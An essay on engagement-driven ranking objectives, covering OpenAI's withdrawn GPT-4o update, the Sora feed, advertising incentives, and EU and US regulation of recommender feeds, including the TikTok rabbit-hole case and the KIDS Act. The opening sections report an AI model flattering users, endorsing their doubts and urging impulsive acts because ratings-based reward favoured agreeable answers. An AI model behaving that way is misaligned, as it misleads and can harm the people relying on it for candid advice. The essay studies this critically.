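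On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

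An invented example shows how that can happen. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If predicted thumbs-up makes up a quarter of the reward, the candid answer gets 0.725 and the flattering one 0.675. If it makes up half, the candid answer gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training can produce flattery without anyone intending it.

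Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are explicit feedback, so the GPT-4o sycophancy episode challenges the view that engagement ranking goes wrong because it relies on behaviour. People can sincerely approve of an answer that does them no good. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's offline tests also looked good, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that decision "the wrong call". It promised to test for flattery in future and to block a release on expert judgement even when the A/B results were good.

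### What OpenAI said it was optimising

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Google's search staff had made the same argument against watch time at YouTube in 2011. OpenAI also began to suggest breaks during long conversations.

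In the same statement, OpenAI says it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. But flattery can also bring people back. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users in OpenAI's tests of the withdrawn update had been more likely to return to it daily. In 2025 experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering assistant became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

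That October, according to the same *New York Times* report, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that a newer and safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily active users by the end of the year. This doesn't contradict the August statement, which had openly mentioned return visits. But of the statement's two measures, return visits became the numerical target, and they are much easier to count than whether somebody has done what they came for.

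Assistants still flatter users, though the flattery now seems concentrated in certain subjects. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, used a classifier to look for flattery in conversations where people sought personal guidance. It found flattery in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, according to figures Willison quoted on his software blog in May 2026. A company that publishes such rates has at least made flattery something its staff can be asked to reduce, but these rates depend on what Anthropic's own classifier counts as flattery.

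### The Sora feed

OpenAI had a chance to apply its principles to a feed when it launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, in September 2025. At launch, OpenAI said it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the app to maximise creation. People could instruct the recommender in ordinary language, and the app would regularly ask about their well-being. In a statement Messina quoted on Product Hunt, OpenAI also said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for using Sora. If they did not, and OpenAI could not fix the problem, it would close the service.

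The feed's signals were more ordinary. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists views, likes, comments, remixes (new versions of other people's videos) and requests to see less of something, and says the system might also draw on a person's ChatGPT history. Fortune (2025) described both Sora and Vibes, Meta's rival feed of AI videos, as recommending videos based on past engagement. Using these signals doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because a company can treat engagement as evidence while ranking for something else. Favouring videos that inspire people to make their own is a really different objective from maximising engagement.

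The team reported some success by that measure. Nearly all users made a video on their first day and 70 per cent did so when they came back, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. But making videos is also a form of engagement, and the number made doesn't show whether anyone's life was better. Sora closed in April 2026. OpenAI's notice on the feed philosophy page gives no reason, so the closure doesn't show whether the app passed its six-month test.

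### Advertising changes the incentive

When an assistant is funded by subscriptions, the company spends money on computing for each extra message and earns nothing more from it, provided the customer stays. If the assistant carries advertising, an extra message is a chance to show another advertisement. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States for people who used ChatGPT free or on its cheapest paid plan. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers and repeated that it did not optimise for time spent. Outsiders can check the first promise by comparing answers with and without advertisements, but they would need the company's records to check the second, because it concerns internal targets.

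Meta already had an advertising business when it added an assistant. In December 2025 it began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see, in most of the countries where it operates. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking may see hiking groups and advertisements for boots in their feed. The system has learned the interest from the person's own words, as Rich's librarian would have, and Meta can sell advertisers access to it. Jaron Lanier predicted in 1995 that advertisers would find a use for software that learned about its users.

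### Can instructions replace the objective?

The best argument for instructions is that they remove much of the guesswork. A system that has only clicks must infer whether a person who lingers on dieting videos enjoys them or wants them gone, which the person could say in one sentence. Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen proposed in 2016 that recommenders ask people about their goals, and language models have made the answers usable. Giving instructions has also become easier. Tapestry's users had to write filters in a query language, while Threads users can type a request in plain language.

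Current tools mostly change a feed's topics and leave its objective the same. If somebody asks Instagram for more running videos, the system still has to choose among thousands of them. Unless the company has changed the ranking score, the system will choose the ones most likely to hold that person's attention, which may be arguments about shoes rather than training advice. If the person asks for less politics, the same system chooses what replaces it. Most people write no instructions and get the default feed.

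The default therefore matters more than the instructions for most users. Published evidence at the end of 2026 shows that the default on the largest feeds still depends mainly on predicted engagement. Instructions could do more if people could use them to set a feed's aim as well as its topics. One of the Sora principles that Messina quoted was that users should be able to ask for videos that would leave them more relaxed, or for a feed that lasted only a set time.

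## 2022–2026: legislators and courts examine the ranking objective

For years legislators argued about content, such as which posts a platform had to remove, and let companies choose the default objective of their feeds. In *Can platforms’ algorithms be regulated effectively, or at least practically?*, Figueiredo (2025) describes regulators around the world turning to design, especially engagement-driven algorithms. Frances Haugen's disclosures had given them a detailed example.

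Laws and lawsuits aimed at design also had firmer legal ground than those aimed at content. In the European Union (EU), the member states decide what content is suitable for children, because they control cultural policy. Dreyer argues in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the EU can regulate recommenders and notifications under its single-market powers, because they are largely independent of the content they deliver. In the United States, the First Amendment limits laws about speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from most claims over what their users post. American lawyers therefore began to sue over the features that kept people watching.

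### The Digital Services Act

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022, and it has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. They must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance and describe any options users have to change the parameters, but they don't have to publish the numerical weights.

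Article 38 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour. People can therefore leave the personalised feed, but the rule does not change what that feed maximises. The alternative may also maximise engagement, since a list of the country's most-watched videos needs no user model. The option is also less useful if users' choices do not last. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the alternative.

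Articles 34 and 35 come closer to regulating the ranking objective. The largest platforms must assess how the design of their recommenders contributes to "systemic risks", including risks to mental health, and must reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The company makes the first assessment, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can reject it.

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the Commission issued non-binding guidelines on how to comply. The Knight-Georgetown Institute called them the first regulatory framework to separate implicit engagement signals from explicit user input. Under the guidelines, platforms should not use implicit signals in minors' feeds unless this serves the child's best interests, and should rely more on surveys and topics that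 users choose.

### The case against TikTok's "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken Articles 34 and 35. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. It says the system treats repeated watching as a sign of interest even when the video may be distressing the viewer.

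A simplified model shows how quickly a feed can narrow. Suppose each topic's share of today's videos equals its share of yesterday's viewing time. Suppose also that a tenth of a teenager's videos are about sadness, and that she watches each of them for 30 seconds and every other video for 15. Sad videos then take up 18 per cent of her viewing time, so they make up 18 per cent of her feed the next day. The ratio of sad videos to others doubles daily, and their share rises to 31, 47 and 64 per cent over the following three days. The result is the same whether she lingers because the videos comfort her or upset her. If pressing "not interested" once halves the ratio, it undoes only one day's growth.

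*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and system design experts. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, from trends such as "what I eat in a day", to show that harmless-looking videos can do damage through repetition. They did not examine the exact algorithm, and officials said they had enough information without it.

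The Commission also judged TikTok's safeguards ineffective. TikTok uses what it calls dispersion to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row, but the Commission found that this did not reduce repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" option stopped working after a while. According to the press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the option lost its effect because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something.

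The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. It also wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend content, which goes further than giving stated preferences more weight. TikTok plays videos without a click, so viewing time is its only evidence about many of them. Viewing time also helps identify videos that disappoint people, as YouTube found with misleading fight footage. Without it, TikTok would need far more ratings or survey answers, or would have to rely on likes, which can create the same loop.

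In a statement quoted by AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted its platform's architecture. It said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

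Outsiders cannot judge the Commission's tests, because officials keep the methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. The best public evidence is TikTok's own risk report for 2025, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok accepted in the report that repeated viewing of permitted videos may harm well-being. It rated the risk from online engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, but did not state how much repetition its dispersion models allow. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals are not evidence about dispersion, which acts on videos that the rules permit. Isola also objects that TikTok measured its user controls by how many people adopted them rather than by their effect.

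This supports the charge that TikTok assessed the risk badly, but it doesn't show how many people end up in rabbit holes or how much harm the repetition causes.

### How it differs from the earlier findings

In February 2026, the Commission had already made a preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive design. *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children* (Tamsut, 2026) reports that the finding covered infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender, which the Commission said could put users' brains into "autopilot mode". The Commission also found that TikTok's time-management tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt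 its recommender.

On 10 July the Commission announced a similar finding about Facebook and Instagram (Moon, 2026, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). Meta had to disable features such as infinite scrolling, according to Fortune (2026). Another finding that month, against TikTok, concerned the protection of minors.

The addictive-design findings are mainly about features that make it hard to stop watching, whereas the November finding is about how the feed chooses the next video. TikTok could insert a break after every ten videos and still fill each batch with weight-loss videos. The February finding also mentioned TikTok's recommender, but in November the Commission named a particular signal and asked for its removal. Officials described the November case as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender,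 which slightly overstates its novelty.

### A safety feature withheld from a tenth of users

Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American boy, killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of TikTok videos about sadness and suicide. An internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg in August 2026, found that he had been in a control group of about 10 per cent of users. TikTok had withheld from this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Martin reports that American senators demanded an explanation that month.

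Companies normally test whether a change works by withholding it from some users, and a company that gave a safety feature to everyone at once might never discover that it was useless. The disclosure doesn't show that the feature would have saved Nasca. The Commission now argues that TikTok's later measures against repetition are ineffective, and a good control group could help confirm or refute that claim.

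People in an ordinary A/B test have none of the protections of a medical trial, in which patients agree to take part, an ethics committee approves the plan, and researchers can stop early if the treatment clearly works. Companies tend to treat the existing version as a safe baseline, which is reasonable when testing a new button colour but not when testing a change meant to remove a known danger.

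The size of the group also needs a justification. Suppose 1 per cent of users get stuck in a run of harmful videos, and a company wants to know whether a safety feature lowers this to 0.95 per cent. With about 620,000 people in each group, the company would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A tenth of a platform with hundreds of millions of users is tens of millions of people. Companies sometimes use one large group to test many changes together for convenience, but this leaves more people without the safety feature than the test of that feature requires.

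### The KIDS Act and engagement signals

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to protect minors online, the EU KIDS Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* puts most emphasis on a minimum age of 15 for opening one's own account on many social networks and video platforms. Article 10 concerns ranking and would apply to everyone under 18. As Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, describes it, a recommender system for minors must:

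- give "priority and primary weight" to preferences that users state explicitly;
- disable by default any recommendation driven by implicit engagement signals from a minor's behaviour;
- not rely on personal data collected outside the service;
- not suggest content that puts minors' privacy, safety or security at risk, including through repetition.

Platforms would also have to evaluate these systems with measures of quality, safety and mental health.

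Martin describes a weaker rule, under which platforms could not rely "solely" on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A system that put 99 per cent of its weight on viewing time and 1 per cent on chosen topics would satisfy that rule but break Article 10 as Rijo reports it. The words "by default" also imply that somebody can switch the signals back on. If that took only a single tap, platforms could prompt teenagers to do it as soon as they signed up.

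The proposed KIDS Act would also affect many adults. According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), the Act's design rules would apply unless the platform had established that a user was over 18, so an adult who had not been through an age check would get the feed designed for minors. Article 9 would separately forbid designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, including autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks.

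A second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, covers consumers more generally. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first to use "addictive design" in the operative part of an EU law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree to both proposals and may change them. The Parliament has already gone at least as far on ranking, with its members calling for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

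### Verdicts and a settlement in the United States

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman. She had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine, and she said their design had made her a compulsive user and damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, 70 per cent of it from Meta. Both companies rejected the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal. Her lawyers had focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, partly to avoid Section 230. The verdict covered these features together, so it doesn't establish that ranking by engagement is negligent in itself.

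In the same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services, and imposed $375 million in penalties. In the second phase of the trial, held to decide how Meta should repair the damage, Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared its platforms to factories and the harm to children to their pollution. In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and introduce new safeguards, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

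The safeguards include warnings, hidden "like" counts and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. That is about three hours a day, during which the feed may still show whatever holds a child's attention longest. Biedscheid did not restrict algorithmic recommendations, autoplay or infinite scroll, reasoning that Meta's competitors use them too and that restricting only Meta would harm the company. This is also an argument for legislation, which would bind all the competitors at once. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal.

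Later that month Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion, including court-enforceable child-safety rules. Stonelake (2026), in *Meta’s Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law*, argues that the agreement proves the rules are feasible. She is not neutral, as a former Meta director who has sued the company, but Meta would find it hard to call the rules impossible after agreeing to follow them. She also warns that the same rules would not survive constitutional review if a legislature imposed them broadly.

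### New York and California

New York passed a law on "addictive feeds" in 2024. Platforms need a parent's consent to show a minor a feed that selects or orders posts using information about the minor or their device. Exceptions include posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow. The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules for applying it. She published a draft of them in September 2025.

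California passed a similar law in 2024. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged it, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed most of it to stand. The court blocked a requirement to let minors hide "like" counts. It also held that individual companies would have to bring some of the arguments about feeds, because those arguments depend on how each company's algorithm works. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own suits that November.

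Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* that California went further in September 2026, banning personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s. Penalties can reach $50,000 per child, and only the state can enforce the ban, according to Rijo (2026) in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*.

### Is a ranking objective a form of speech?

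Companies argue that choosing and ordering posts is an editorial decision, like laying out a newspaper's front page, and that the First Amendment protects it. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), describing a platform's curation of posts under its own standards as expressive. But it expressly left open whether that reasoning covers a feed that responds only to what users do online.

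Companies usually defend engagement ranking by saying that the feed simply gives people what they want. This defence fits that exception well, because a company that makes it is denying that the feed expresses the company's own views. A company has a stronger claim to be speaking when it demotes hateful or false posts. A court might therefore give the most protection to feeds with editorial standards and the least to those that maximise viewing time.

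Section 230, which prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of somebody else's words, creates a second difficulty for the companies. The more a company defends its feed as its own expression, the harder it is to describe the recommendations as somebody else's. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered a case in which TikTok had recommended a video about a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died after attempting it. The court reasoned that if a platform's ranking is its own speech, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 does not cover it. Other appeals courts had held that Section 230 does protect recommendations.

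Supporters of the state laws reply that the laws do not restrict any idea. A child in New York can still search for any video or follow anyone who posts. The companies answer that, with billions of posts online, banning the recommendation of something nearly amounts to preventing people from finding it, and that minors also have a right to receive information. That objection is stronger against a ban on personalised feeds than against a rule about which signals such feeds may use.

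### Checking ages

A law that protects only minors requires platforms to know who is a minor. Identity checks may expose everyone's personal data, while estimating age from behaviour means watching children more closely. In New Mexico, a federal privacy law stops the court from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13, even to find out their age. Peter Ormerod, a law professor quoted by ABC News, thinks age checks can protect privacy, "but it is not easy".

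Platforms could avoid most checks by giving everybody the protected feed and asking only those who want a different one to prove their age. The KIDS Act's design rules partly take this approach. The Act would still require platforms to find existing account holders under 15. Dreyer notes that platforms could skip the check where they are highly confident of a person's age, for example because the account is old enough or has a credit card attached. But adults who want the usual feed would have to give up some privacy.

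### Defining an "addictive" feed

Legislators have tried several definitions, and each misses something.

| Rule | What it targets | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New York (2024) | Use of information about the minor to choose or order posts | Compulsive videos shown to everyone alike |
| California (2026) | Personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s | The same, if the child starts each video |
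| KIDS Act, Article 9 (proposed) | Designs likely to encourage compulsive use | An agreed threshold for "compulsive" |
| KIDS Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Implicit engagement signals from minors | Explicit feedback that rewards the wrong things |

New York's definition would cover a feed that ranked videos by a child's own predicted answer to "was this worth your time?", but not a feed that showed every child in the state the same stream of celebrity clips. In Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people overuse a service because its content is "moreish", and content can be moreish without being personalised.

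Article 10 targets the evidence more precisely, but the boundary between implicit and explicit feedback is unclear. A platform could present a "like" as a stated preference, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute counts likes as engagement. Thumbs-up ratings, which are explicit feedback, contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in 2025.

### The "Better Feeds" alternative

*Better Feeds*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's 2025 report, proposes regulating the ranking objective directly. Moehring and colleagues argue that laws offering people a choice between today's default feed and a chronological one create "a false choice", because a personalised feed can optimise for something other than engagement. In the 2020 Meta experiments, chronological order increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, which supports their concern about it.

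They want platforms to optimise for long-term user value, which the institute defines as outcomes that match people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". Under their main proposals, platforms would publish the data and weights their recommenders use and the metrics by which they judge their product teams. They would offer a feed designed for long-term value and make it the default for minors. They would also run experiments lasting a year or more, in which some users do not receive design changes, and publish audited results.

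These proposals answer several objections to existing laws, because nobody has to define addiction or remove a lawful post, and children keep the benefits of personalisation. Disclosure would also help with the problem in New Mexico, because regulators could compare what competing companies reward. The long experiments are harder to reconcile with the TikTok disclosure. A sensible rule would keep control groups small and exclude features meant to protect people from serious harm, or at least end tests of those features as soon as the benefit is clear.

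The main weakness is the target, long-term value, because platform staff disagree about how to measure it. A company could choose retention as its metric and call it long-term value. Publishing the metric would reveal that choice, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to accept it.

European regulators also have to decide how far to restrict the use of behavioural data. A platform that ranks by survey answers has to predict most of those answers, and viewing time and clicks improve its predictions. The 2025 guidelines discourage platforms from processing these implicit signals about minors at all, which would make the predictions worse. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has asked the Commission to explain how platforms should make predictions from explicit preferences. A narrower rule could let a platform use viewing time to estimate what a child would say about a video, but forbid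 it to rank videos by how long the child is likely to watch. This rule would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can more easily see whether a system receives viewing time than what the system uses it for.
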